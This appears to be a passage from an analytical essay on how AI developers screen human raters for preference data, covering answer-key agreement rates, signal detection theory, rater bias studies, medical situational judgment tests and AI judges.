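OpenAI wanted a team whose members could together recognize sensitive content in many areas, but it said it could not legally hire contractors based on demographic criteria. So it asked candidates, "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?" This was the only part of the test designed with the whole team in mind.

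Asking people what they know rather than what group they belong to fits Rawls's refusal to define competence by race or class. A candidate who named a group might also have had the direct experience of its interests that Rawls valued most.

But the question measured how comfortable candidates felt. Hume observes that everyone claims to have delicacy, and job applicants have more reason than most to claim it. Rawls's reasonable judge, who tries to know her own biases, might list fewer groups than someone who had never thought about the matter, and could look worse as a result. OpenAI could have checked the claims by having candidates label items about the groups they named and comparing their labels with those of members of those groups, but the published procedure doesn't include this step.

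Only one of the 19 raters who answered a voluntary survey was 55 or older, so the team's range of experience was limited in at least one respect. A young rater can imagine being an old man who is losing his memory and may lose his house, but the screening procedure would not have shown whether these raters could.

None of the four parts tested whether candidates would reconsider a view after hearing a new argument. The test also had no questions about candidates' own moral leanings, though their written answers might have revealed some of them.

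### How much of the work was openly moral

Raters rarely faced an explicit moral question. Of the prompts used to train the reward model, 1.1% included a request for a moral judgment and 6.9% had sensitive content. For the prompts to which raters wrote model answers, the shares were 0.3% and 0.9%. If the reward-model shares held for all 33,000 or so prompts in that set, about 370 included a request for a moral judgment and about 2,300 had sensitive content. These estimates are rough because OpenAI changed what it recorded about prompts during the project.

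The writing test used a kind of prompt that made up less than 1% of the writing work. That may have been reasonable, because poor work could do the most damage in rare cases. Pilots practice for engine failures for the same reason, though most of them will never have one.

The figures also miss moral questions that the customer doesn't ask. The daughter asks for a letter, not whether sending it would be right, so her request would count as text generation, the largest category of customer requests at 45.6%, and not as a request for a moral judgment. Whether it also counted as sensitive would depend on the person labeling it. OpenAI's contractors did that labeling, and the company had chosen its training raters partly because they agreed with the researchers about what was sensitive. A problem that they and the researchers both tended to overlook would be in the other 93%. On the other hand,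 the 6.9% presumably includes political and sexual text that raised no moral difficulty. The published figures therefore can't establish what share of prompts had something morally at stake, though it could be well above 7%.

Individual raters had considerable influence even with 2,300 prompts. Split evenly among 40 people, that is fewer than 60 prompts each, and every ranking gave the reward model several comparisons. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each, so when a rater missed something, there was usually no second answer to reveal it.

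### Whether OpenAI only wanted careful workers

A defender of the test might say that Hume and Rawls are irrelevant because OpenAI needed people who would read closely, follow instructions and not click at random, and never claimed to be looking for wise moral judges. Comparing candidates' answers with the researchers' was an easy way to find such people.

The history of the method partly supports this. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, describes screening as a way to ensure that raters have the necessary skills, with agreement among raters as a check on consistency. For OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers left quality control to Scale AI and later found that the raters' data was worse than the data they had labeled themselves. They kept closer control for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). New raters received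 paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons they were told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who met a minimum standard for speed and for agreement with the researchers. Few people would call that a moral test, and the ranking part of the InstructGPT test seems to derive directly from it.

The other three parts are harder to explain as checks on whether a worker is careful, because such a check wouldn't need questions about cultural groups. Ouyang and colleagues say that they screened candidates because some of the new prompts were sensitive, and that sensitivity to different groups was part of the aim.

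Agreement with researchers is also an imperfect measure of care. A careless candidate disagrees with them at random, while a careful one disagrees when she notices something they missed or weighs it differently, and both kinds of disagreement lower the score. In the 2020 project, researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time on one set of summaries, so careful people who knew the task well might have missed a 75% cutoff there. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not improve the reward model. An examiner can test for care more directly by giving a candidate the same comparison twice, some weeks apart, or by planting an error that anyone reading closely would catch, such as a summary that changes the price of a house.

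The reply's strongest point is about what OpenAI did after hiring. OpenAI chose raters partly for their ability to spot harm, then told them to put helpfulness first while they produced the training data, so that ability had less room to affect their rankings. But it also expected them to take harmful answers into account, guided by the instructions and "their best judgment". A rater who reads the daughter's request carefully will notice that the father is forgetful and that the brother is not supposed to know. She then has to decide whether this is serious enough to outweigh a well-written letter, which careful reading alone cannot settle.

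## Tests marked against the developer's own answers

Several later teams, including Meta, set cutoffs higher than OpenAI's 75% agreement. Meta also gave more detail about what candidates had to do in its screening for Llama 2, a family of language models it released in 2023.

### Meta's four tests for Llama 2

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes four tests. The first took 50 minutes and had three parts, covering grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Candidates needed 90% on the first part to continue and an average score of 4 on the other two to pass.

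The second test had 42 questions. Some were about sensitive topics, some asked candidates to rank answers, and two asked them to write an answer. Candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and score 4 out of 5 for their writing. The 80% applied to the test as a whole, so candidates who ranked answers well could make up for weaker results on sensitive topics.

In the third test, candidates graded answers and ranked different answers to the same prompt. Members of Meta's team had already answered the 31 questions, and candidates passed if they agreed with the team's preferences on at least 27 (87%). In the last test, candidates chose at least six of 18 prompts and wrote answers to them. Staff marked these answers for "production readiness", and candidates needed an average above 4.

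Touvron and colleagues say they tested candidates' reading and writing skills, their understanding of Meta's guidelines, and their "alignment" with its criteria for quality and its rules on sensitive topics. They don't mention sensitivity to the preferences of different groups, which OpenAI had wanted.

The two companies also gave raters different priorities. Meta told the people who wrote answers to put harmlessness before helpfulness whenever a prompt might lead to a problematic answer, while OpenAI had put helpfulness first in its training data. If both had tested candidates on the daughter who wants a letter persuading her forgetful father to sign over his house, a candidate who preferred the warm, effective letter might have been marked right by OpenAI and wrong by Meta for the same moral judgment.

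### How often a good judge would pass

A simple model shows how much depends on the key. Suppose every question has two possible answers, one of them right. The candidate gives the right answer with probability c, and the key records it with probability k. If their mistakes are independent, they match when both are right, which has probability ck, and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − c)(1 − k). The expected agreement rate is therefore

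ck + (1 − c)(1 − k).

For a perfect judge, c is 1 and the rate is k, because she disagrees with the key wherever it is wrong. She would pass Meta's third test only if the key had no more than four errors in 31 questions. Her chance of passing is about 23% if each entry in the key has an 80% chance of being right, and about 81% if each has a 90% chance. This uncertainty comes entirely from the key, so if the key has five or more errors, every perfect judge will fail, however many times she takes the test.

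| Candidate | Chance of 27 or more matches if the key is right 80% of the time | The same if the key is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 23% | 81% |
| Right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes | 7% | 32% |
| Right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes | 1% | 7% |
| Predicts the staff's answer 95% of the time | 98% | 98% |
| Shares every one of the key's errors | 100% | 100% |

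These accuracies are assumptions. Nobody has published a measurement of how often Meta's key was right, and for some of its questions there may be no independent way to check. OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on summaries 73% of the time, which suggests that the range is at least plausible. By the formula, two equally accurate people who make independent mistakes would agree that often if each were right about 84% of the time. A key that combines several people's answers should be more accurate than that, unless they tend to make the same mistakes.

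Meta's questions also asked candidates to give a grade or put several answers in order, rather than just choose between two options. This allows more ways to be wrong, so two people who are both wrong will often give different answers. That lowers the chances of the imperfect judges in the table but doesn't affect the perfect one.

The formula gives the same result if c and k are swapped. A candidate who is right 90% of the time and a key that is right 80% of the time will agree on 74% of questions, and the figure is the same if the candidate is right 80% of the time and the key 90%. A developer who sees only the 74% can't tell whether the candidate or the key was less accurate.

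Still, an imperfect key can put candidates in roughly the right order. As long as it is right more than half the time and mistakes are independent, more accurate candidates will agree with it more often on average. A developer that doubts its key could lower the cutoff, or hire the top scorers regardless of their marks. Neither remedy works if some candidates share the staff's errors, because those candidates will outscore a perfect judge. They might have a similar background to the staff, or be good at guessing what an AI company wants to hear.

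### When a fixed key is fair

A fixed answer key is fair when the cases are clear and the key is sound. For example, a candidate can see that a verb doesn't match its subject without sharing Meta's values. A fixed key can also be fair when the right answer depends on a rule that the candidate can look up, even if she would have written the rule differently.

Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) used a test of this kind in *The Moral Integrity Corpus*. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write short moral rules about chatbots' answers, such as "Breaking the law is wrong". The workers also sorted the rules into six categories: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. These come from moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral views rest on a small number of basic concerns. To qualify, candidates had to answer at least six of seven questions correctly. In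 six of the questions, they chose the category that best fitted a given rule, and in the last, they chose which of four sentences was a properly written rule.

One of the rules was "Lying is wrong", which the key assigns to loyalty. A candidate could reasonably object that a lie told to a stranger betrays nobody's group, and that lying is wrong because it harms or cheats the person who believes it. She would lose the point, but she could find the expected answer without agreeing with it, because the instructions define betrayal partly as wanting to see people lie. Similarly, the expected answer for a rule against sharing medical information without permission is authority, and the definition of authority mentions privacy. The quiz is a fair check that candidates have read the instructions, and candidates can make one mistake and still pass. Rawls's ban on defining a competent judge by her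 verdicts doesn't count against the quiz, because nobody has to treat the score as a sign of moral competence.

Passing the quiz would be a poor sign of moral competence. Psychologists have proposed honesty as a separate moral category, but Ziems and colleagues left it out because they didn't find it in an early look at their data. In the real task, workers could put a rule in several categories or in none, while the quiz accepted only one answer per rule. People also applied the categories quite differently. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match with the reference labels, their scores ranged from 57.3 for care to 30.8 for sanctity.

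Raters who compare answers often have fewer facts they can look up. Meta told its writers to avoid anything that would "promote or enable criminal activities". The daughter's letter might do so, depending on the law where she lives and how much her father still understands, but the request includes neither.

### Why unanimous questions leave out hard cases

Developers can make an answer key more reliable by keeping only the questions on which everyone who wrote it agreed. Another team at Meta did this to screen people who would compare a new model's answers with those of other models. These raters evaluated the model and didn't supply its training data, but the test would have suited either job.

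Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, took 200 prompts from Reddit and Stack Exchange and had a model write two answers to each. Four researchers on the team then chose the better answer or said that neither was significantly better. For the screening test, the team picked ten questions on which all four had agreed, leaving out any with a verdict of "neither" and any that were easy to decide without careful reading. One question in the test's format asked for the best species of moss for a rock garden in the Midwest.

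Candidates needed an agreement rate above 85%, with "neither" counting as half a match. On ten questions, that means at least nine points. They also had to explain each choice in writing, and the team rejected people whose explanations made no sense. It chose 29 workers from 1,000 applicants.

The written explanations were probably more important than they look, because without them a fair number of the 29 could have been lucky guessers. Someone guessing at random between the two answers would match the key on nine or ten questions about 1% of the time, so about 11 in 1,000 such people would pass.

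Requiring unanimity makes errors in the key less likely, but it also changes which questions are in the test. Suppose that 95% of the people who might have written the key would prefer answer A to answer B. Four of them chosen at random will all agree about 81% of the time, so the question will probably stay in the test. If opinion is evenly split, all four will agree only one time in eight, so most such questions drop out. The few that remain do so by chance, and another four people might have agreed on the opposite answer.

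Researchers could easily disagree about the daughter's letter. One might think that a family's property is none of an AI model's business, another might worry about the father, and a third might want to know more before deciding. If they disagree, the question is removed. A request for help with a murder would pass this check, though someone might later remove it for being too easy.

Such a test can still be useful for moral questions. Li and colleagues also removed easy questions, so a candidate had to read closely. A test built the same way could measure what Hume called delicacy reasonably well, by including a faint sign of manipulation that all four researchers had noticed. But it would leave out most cases in which careful people notice the same facts and weigh them differently, which is where a rater most needs moral judgment.

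Ziems and colleagues treated disagreement differently when they built a filter to find chatbot replies with moral content. They asked two workers about each reply and counted it as having moral content if either said yes. They required both workers to agree only on whether the reply was clear, specific and relevant. They reasoned that moral judgments vary more from person to person, so one yes was enough to show that someone might see a moral issue.

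### Situational judgment tests in medicine

Medical schools also mark applicants against experts' opinions, using situational judgment tests, and researchers have studied what the scores predict. In these tests, applicants read about a difficult situation and rate, rank or choose among possible responses. For example, they might read that a fellow student has copied part of an assignment, and then rate how appropriate it would be to speak to him privately first.

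*Situational judgement testing at different stages of undergraduate medical training* (Sahota, Tiffin and colleagues, 2025) describes how test writers produced three such tests in Britain. They began with the critical incident technique, collecting real situations, mostly through workshops, that call for the qualities they wanted. They turned these into scenarios with possible responses, and experts then agreed on how appropriate or effective each response was. One test, for students about to become doctors, had 75 scenarios, ten of which were being tried out and didn't count toward the score.

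The resulting answer keys still record opinions, but they have some advantages over a company's. The experts come from the profession that the candidate wants to join, and test writers can rely on doctors' published standards of conduct. The scoring can also give partial credit for answers close to the experts' choice. Rei, Dupper and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a Situational Judgement Test to Assess Clinical Judgement*, had experts rank five responses to each of 30 scenarios, then tested several ways of marking, including one based on the distance between a student's choice and the experts' favorite. Under that method, a student who picked the second-best response would score higher than one who picked the worst, whereas a developer who counts only exact matches would mark both wrong.

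Sahota and colleagues linked the three tests to the records of 705 students at Nottingham's medical school, about 65 of whom had at least one recorded lapse in professional conduct. The table gives each test's reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well a test's questions agree with one another and has a maximum of 1. An odds ratio of 0.64 means that the odds of a lapse were 36% lower for each additional standard deviation in a student's score.

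| Test | When students took it | Reliability | Odds ratio for a lapse | Odds ratio after adjusting for academic and cognitive scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University Clinical Aptitude Test | On applying | 0.81–0.86 | 0.85 (not significant) | 0.92 (not significant) |
| Nottingham's own test | Second year | 0.52–0.54 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| UK Foundation Programme test | Near graduation | 0.84–0.85 | 0.66 | 0.77 (not significant) |

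The test with the lowest reliability had the strongest link with conduct. Sahota and colleagues think this is partly because it closely followed what the school taught about professionalism and depended less on general cognitive ability. With so few lapses, the estimates are rough and their margins of error overlap, so the order of the three tests could be partly due to chance. The study counted lapses at any time during medical school. Many must have happened before students took the final test, so "predict" is too strong a word for that test.

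Even the strongest result is little help in predicting whether a particular student will have a lapse, since most low scorers never had one recorded. About 9% of students had a lapse overall, so an odds ratio of 0.64 implies a risk of roughly 6% for a student one standard deviation above average and 14% for a student one standard deviation below.

An earlier national study found that the admission test predicted formal sanctions against students. It used scores from the test's first year, when applicants had little practice material. Coaching and practice can raise scores on such tests by about half a standard deviation, and Sahota and colleagues suspect that this has made the admission test less predictive since. In their own data, scores from the first year were somewhat more strongly linked with lapses than scores from later years. Companies that reuse a screening test could have the same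 problem once candidates share the answers.

Letting candidates write or record their own responses doesn't clearly improve prediction. In *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education*, MacIntosh, Henning and colleagues (2026) combined 100 results from 27 studies of such tests. The average correlation with later or related performance was 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An earlier review, mostly of tests with fixed answers, found 0.32. The two reviews covered different kinds of students and outcomes, so the format may not explain the gap. When the outcome closely matched what the test was meant to measure, the correlation for written and spoken tests was also 0.32. One of the researchers on the 2026 review works for a company that makes such a test.

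A correlation of 0.22 can still be useful to a school. MacIntosh and colleagues estimate that a program admitting 179 of 548 applicants would raise the share of students who do better than average in fieldwork from 50% to about 60%. But only seven of the 100 results concerned behavior or professionalism specifically. Far more concerned other parts of the selection process, so many of the results show that people who impress one set of examiners also tend to impress another.

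It is also not quite settled what the tests measure, though schools use them widely, as de Leng, Stegers‐Jager and colleagues (2018) point out in *Integrity situational judgement test for medical school selection*. Questions about what a person *should* do tend to measure knowledge, while questions about what she *would* do reveal more of her attitudes. *Evaluating professionalism in medical undergraduates using selected response questions* (2011) raises the argument that knowing the ethical course is no evidence that a person intends to follow it, but is an essential prerequisite. This seems a fair defense of testing for knowledge, since a low score may reveal a real gap, even though a high score doesn't show how the person will behave.

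The gap between knowledge and conduct is probably smaller for raters than for doctors, because raters give judgments both in the test and on the job. But a rater's score might not predict how she will judge after several hundred prompts, or on cases unlike those in the test. Neither Touvron and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report whether higher scorers went on to produce better ratings. Li and colleagues did check another requirement against people's work. They at first accepted only workers with Amazon's "Master" qualification, then dropped the rule because those workers cost more and weren't significantly better.

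### AI judges that agree with people

Language models can do well on these tests too. According to MacIntosh and colleagues, several have matched or outperformed people on situational judgment tests. Developers accept raters who agree with the people chosen as the standard, and researchers accept AI models as judges of other models' answers for much the same reason.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI assistants support people's control over their own lives, for instance by leaving an important decision to the user. OpenAI's o3 model scored their answers against a rubric. To check o3, the researchers had 468 paid workers assess 900 of the answers, with about five workers per answer. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.583 between o3 and the average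 human score, but only 0.320 between individual workers and the average of the other workers.

This shows that o3 was better than a typical worker at predicting what workers thought on average. Some of its advantage may come from consistency, since people get tired and click the wrong button. But a worker who notices something the others missed, as Sancho's kinsmen did, will also be further from the average.

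Sturgeon and colleagues caution that the workers are not a source of ground truth. When they reviewed cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, they tended to side with o3, and they suggest that the workers may have lacked knowledge or time. They may well be right, but this means that agreement with the workers counted in o3's favor, while disagreement counted mostly against the workers. The researchers' own opinion was the final standard, just as the companies' opinions were when they wrote answer keys.

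They also found that o3 and three other AI judges agreed with one another fairly closely, and took the higher agreement among newer models as encouraging. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the models' mistakes were independent, but models trained on similar text may share errors. Shared errors raise agreement between two AI judges, just as they do between a candidate and an answer key.

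Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, went further and designed an AI judge to reach a chosen rate of agreement with people. The judge gives a verdict only when it is confident enough, and otherwise passes the comparison to a stronger model. If the strongest model isn't confident enough either, the comparison gets no verdict. The team used 500 human judgments to set the required confidence, so that the verdicts would very probably match the human majority at the chosen rate. With a target of 85% on real chatbot conversations, the models gave verdicts on 63% of comparisons and met the target in 91% of trial runs. The models were from the GPT-4 generation, and newer ones might give verdicts on more comparisons.

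The team then asked three to five people about each of a set of comparisons. On average, 90.2% chose the majority answer when the method gave a verdict, compared with 81.5% when it gave none. The method therefore tended to skip the more disputed comparisons, much as Li and colleagues removed questions on which their researchers disagreed. Skipping these comparisons is better than guessing, and a developer could send them to people with more time and information. If the developer discards them instead, the model will learn mostly from cases on which people already agree.

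A screening test may have selected the raters who make up the human majority. Suppose a developer's staff missed the word "before" in the daughter's request, and some candidates who noticed it failed the test. An AI judge that later noticed the word too would disagree with the raters who had passed, and the developer would have a reason to trust the judge less.

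## Testing sensitivity to harm

An agreement rate can mislead even when every entry in the answer key is right. In a flagging test, a candidate has to notice signs of harm in a text and then decide whether they are strong enough to report. Two candidates may notice these signs equally well but differ in how readily they flag them. A score that counts only matches with the key doesn't separate the ability to notice harm from the readiness to flag it, so it can pass one candidate and fail the other.

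### Two raters who discriminate equally well

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate noticing something from reporting it. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), an account of fairness methods from inside a large technology company, applies the theory to people who label posts as bullying. The theory assumes that every text gives the rater an impression of harm, which may be weak or strong. Harmful texts give stronger impressions on average, but a few harmless texts seem worse than a few harmful ones. The rater flags a text when the impression exceeds her threshold.

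A tester needs two figures to estimate both her discrimination and her threshold. The hit rate is the share of harmful items that she flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that she flags. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", has a standard formula, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) also uses to study when AI models act:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

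The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. A rater who flags harmful and harmless items equally often has a d′ of 0. A rater's threshold is −z(false-alarm rate), which is how far above the average harmless item an impression must be before she flags it.

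Suppose rater A flags 90% of harmful items and 40% of harmless ones. Her d′ is 1.28 − (−0.25), or 1.53. Rater B flags 70% and 15%, so her d′ is 0.52 − (−1.04), or 1.56. They distinguish harmful from harmless text almost equally well, but B needs a much stronger sign of harm before she flags an item. The table shows how often each would agree with a perfect answer key.

| Rater | d′ | Threshold | Score if 20% of items are harmful | Score if 50% are | Score if 80% are |
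|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.53 | 0.25 | 66% | 75% | 84% |
| B | 1.56 | 1.04 | 82% | 77.5% | 73% |
| Someone who never flags | 0 | None low enough to reach | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Someone who always flags | 0 | None | 20% | 50% | 80% |

With a cutoff of 75%, B passes only the test with few harmful items, and A passes only the test with many. The candidate who never flags anything also passes the first test. OpenAI used the same cutoff but has not published what share of its flagging items were sensitive, so outsiders cannot tell which kind of rater its test favored.

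A test that copies the proportions raters will meet at work would favor people who rarely flag, because harmless posts on social media far outnumber toxic ones, as *Defining and Detecting Toxicity on Social Media* (2021) notes. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of an AI model that assesses damaged buildings, describes the opposite case. If a test contains many dangerous buildings, a model that condemns buildings readily can score higher while being no better, or even worse, at telling dangerous buildings from safe ones.

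The tester can solve this by calculating d′ from the answers she already has, but she needs a long test to get a precise estimate. With 50 items, ten of them harmful, rater A could easily get an estimate below 1 or above 2. Rater A would also flag all ten harmful items about 35% of the time, and since z(100%) is infinite, the tester would then have to apply a small correction. The theory also simplifies by assuming two bell curves of equal width, and *Fairness On The Ground* warns that it gives wrong estimates when many items are truly ambiguous and form a third group. A low d′ also doesn't show whether a rater failed to perceive the harm or was just in a hurry.

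### Thresholds and the cost of mistakes

A rater's threshold for flagging texts can reflect a moral judgment about which mistakes are worse. Suppose that missing a harmful text is c times as bad as flagging a harmless one, and that a rater thinks a text has probability p of being harmful. The expected loss is pc if she leaves it alone and 1 − p if she flags it, so she should flag it when p is more than 1/(1 + c). If missing a harmful text is four times as bad as flagging a harmless one, she should flag any text with more than a 20% chance of being harmful.

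*Fairness On The Ground* also does this calculation in reverse, starting with people's choices and working out how bad each kind of error would have to be to justify them. If half of the items are harmful, rater A flags as though a miss were 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm, while rater B flags as though a false alarm were 1.5 times as bad as a miss.

Neither of them has necessarily misperceived anything. With the daughter's letter, a miss could mean that her father loses his home, while a false alarm could insult an honest daughter whose father has always wanted her to have it. The two mistakes hurt different people, and someone who had imagined everyone's position, as Rawls required, might still find one worse than the other.

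A developer can reasonably want all its raters to use the same threshold, but it can get that without rejecting people, by telling raters how bad it considers each kind of mistake. *Fairness On The Ground* cites psychological research in which people changed their thresholds when they had an incentive to, and training after hiring may also change them. The developer can also adjust the ratings. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) used a statistical model to estimate how strict each rater was, separately from how hateful each comment was, and removed only raters whose labels appeared to be of poor quality. Discrimination is probably harder to teach, so it is the better quality to select for.

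### How attitudes and identities affect flagging

People can differ widely in how much they flag. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, had ten people read the same 3,000 social media comments about immigration and mark those they thought racist. Each rater marked between 379 and 1,575 comments. Two of the raters had the same estimated discrimination, 1.47 on the study's scale, but their thresholds were 2.03 and 0.03. The rater with the higher threshold marked about one comment in eight, while a threshold near 0 on this scale means marking about half.

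Different thresholds explained only part of the disagreement between raters. The statistical model divided the ten raters into a group of six and a group of four, each with its own ordering of the comments from least to most racist. The two orderings were similar but far from identical (correlation 0.60), and they differed most on comments that mixed political opinion with possible hostility. If two people order the comments differently, changing their thresholds will not make them agree. All ten raters came from similar backgrounds, so a more varied group might have differed more.

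An older study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), connects such differences with raters' beliefs. It asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, and measured their attitudes with questionnaires. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs gave much lower racism ratings to posts with anti-Black content (a correlation of −0.57) and slightly higher ones to harmless posts in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans (0.09). Raters with a generally high threshold would have rated both lower. The second correlation is very small, but in a further study with 571 posts, conservative raters also rated posts in the dialect as more racist.

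Sap and colleagues also found that people who described themselves as more empathetic rated the anti-Black posts as more racist, with a correlation of 0.29. This fits Rawls's view that a judge must sympathize with the people affected, but the correlation is modest and people may overstate their empathy in questionnaires.

A rater may also have different thresholds for different victims. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied about 4,300 Black and white raters of social media comments and adjusted for how hateful each comment appeared to be overall. For the typical Black rater, the odds of choosing a higher hatefulness rating were 1.42 times as high when a comment targeted Black people as when it targeted white people. For the typical white rater, they were 0.97 times as high. Black raters may have used a lower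 threshold for insults to their own group, or they may have recognized insults that others missed. We can't tell which from the ratings alone, because nobody had an independent record of how hateful the comments were.

*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) used a statistical model that normally measures examinees' ability from their right and wrong answers. Because the researchers assumed no right answers about hate speech, they interpreted the score as a tendency to flag text as hateful. A developer that trusts its answer key could interpret similar scores as ability.

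The choice of answer key can also determine which people seem insensitive to harm. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) analyzed harm ratings of AI-generated images from people of different ethnicities, ages and genders. Higher scores from Latino and East Asian groups were the least reliable sign of greater harm when the standard was the verdicts of trained raters following guidelines. When the same ratings were compared with those of the rest of the crowd, higher scores from Black groups were the least reliable. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines may have covered harms to marginalized groups that the crowd tended to overlook, and they warn against using their measures to exclude groups.

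Agreement cutoffs can therefore exclude a larger share of one group than another, even if nobody intends it. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured how well raters matched the majority's labels on whether texts were positive or negative. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, white raters averaged 0.42 and Black raters 0.37. The gap is small compared with the differences within each group, but a cutoff near the average would exclude a larger share of the Black raters.

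Language models also differ from people in both threshold and discrimination. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) placed nine models on a scale of hatefulness built from human ratings, and all nine flagged more readily than the median person. Among 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have higher thresholds. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) compared how well models and people detected moral values in posts and news articles. On average, people missed 52.7% of the moral content and had a false-alarm rate of 10.1%, while the models missed 19.4% and had a false-alarm rate of 16.1%. The formula above gives a d′ of about 1.2 for people and 1.9 for the models, so the models' higher hit rate came partly from better discrimination. However, the researchers inferred which texts had moral content from the raters' and models' own labels, so the comparison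 had no independent standard.

When a candidate misses an item, the tester can learn more by asking her about it afterward. She may never have noticed the word "before" in the daughter's request, in which case she missed a fact. But if she points to the word at once and explains why she still wouldn't flag the request, she saw the sign of harm and gave it less weight.

### How food companies test tasters

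Food and drink companies often screen tasters with a triangle test. The taster gets three coded cups, two holding the same drink and one a slightly different drink, and must pick the odd one out. The tester varies the order of the cups among six possibilities. Someone who is guessing will be right a third of the time, so they have only about a 2% chance of getting at least eight out of 12. By making the difference fainter each round, the tester can find out how delicate the taster's palate is, in Hume's sense. Answers are scored against a record of which drink went into which cup, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

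The test also makes thresholds irrelevant. The taster has to choose a cup even if she isn't sure, so being cautious doesn't put her at a disadvantage. Similarly, a developer could show candidates one harmful and one harmless text and ask which is worse. A formula in *Fairness On The Ground* gives rater A about an 86% chance of choosing correctly and rater B about 87%. They would have almost the same chance of passing, and the developer would no longer have to decide what share of the test should be harmful.

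A flagging test in which raters decide whether a text is harmful combines noticing what is in the text with judging whether it is bad, which is one reason its results are hard to interpret. Food companies usually separate detection from judgment. They use trained tasters to detect and describe flavors, and ask ordinary customers which product they prefer.

Experience does not make wine judges' verdicts reliable. In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition*, Robert Hodgson (2008) reported an experiment on 65 to 70 expert judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Without telling the judges, the organizers served each panel three glasses from the same bottle among its other wines. Only about 10% of the judges kept their scores for the identical wine within one medal category. Another 10% sometimes gave it both a bronze and a gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they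 disliked.

Hodgson could detect judges' mistakes without an answer key, because a judge who gives the same wine a bronze and a gold has made at least one mistake. Repeating items in a screening test would likewise expose unreliable raters, but it wouldn't identify perceptive ones, since a judge who gave every wine a silver would be perfectly consistent.

### Checks that do not rely on the staff's verdicts

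The closest equivalent of the triangle test is a pair of texts with one known difference. In one version of the daughter's request, she wants the house signed over before her brother hears of it, and in the other, after he has seen the papers. Candidates could read the two versions separated by other requests and describe the father's position in each. Because the tester knows what she changed, she can check whether a candidate noticed it before she has decided which letter an AI model should write.

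Changes that should not affect the verdict are just as useful. A tester could write the same cheerful post in standard English and in African American English, or give the daughter a different surname. If a candidate flags one version and not the other, she has probably shown a prejudice, whichever verdict is right. The tester can detect this even if the key's writers share the prejudice, because he compares the candidate's two verdicts with each other and not with the key.

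The people affected can report harms that the developer's staff would not have thought of. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) argues that members of a group are usually well placed to judge whether a statement harms that group, because they would suffer most from it and probably have the most relevant experience. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) found that raters who identified with the people a comment discussed gave more nuanced ratings than randomly chosen raters. For the letter about the house, a tester could consult old people whose relatives have pressed them for property, and ask which phrases they now recognize as pressure.

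Their answers would be good evidence of how such pressure feels and what it leads to. They would be weaker evidence of how readily a rater should flag it, since people who have suffered a harm may reasonably want a lower threshold than those who would have to deal with the false alarms. Members of a group also disagree. Some victims never learn they were harmed, such as a father who signs the papers, forgets, and tells everyone how kind his daughter has been.

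Later consequences are the closest thing to an independent check on a candidate's judgment of harm, like the key in Hume's cask that confirmed what the wine tasters had detected. A tester could collect old cases in which a relative asked for property, including some that ended in a court finding of undue influence and some that left the family content. She would remove the endings and ask candidates which cases worried them. A candidate who picked out the cases that ended badly would have shown that she could recognize danger from its early signs, even if the company's staff had missed them.

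Such cases are slow and expensive to collect, and an AI developer rarely learns what a user did with an answer. The outcomes are also imperfect evidence, because a reckless transfer may turn out well by luck and a careful one may end in a lawsuit. Courts see only cases that somebody discovered and could afford to bring, so a collection of court cases would contain few of the quietest and most successful manipulations. Collecting more cases should roughly even out the luck, but it would not add the manipulations that never reached court.

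### Whether a tester can plant harm

Every test of this kind faces the objection that its answer key contains the tester's moral opinions, however carefully she writes the items. She can measure how much iron she adds to wine, but she has to decide what harm is before she can put it in a letter. Even in *Fairness On The Ground*, the "ground truth" about bullying is an expert's reading of the company's policy, so a high d′ shows that a rater can distinguish what the expert calls bullying from what the expert doesn't. Mishra and colleagues concede the same about their own measures, which treat the true severity of a harm as something nobody can observe directly.

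The objection is right about harm as a whole, but a tester can add the details that make a letter harmful, such as a mention of the father's poor memory or a false statement about the law. People who disagree about what the AI model should do can still agree that these details are there.

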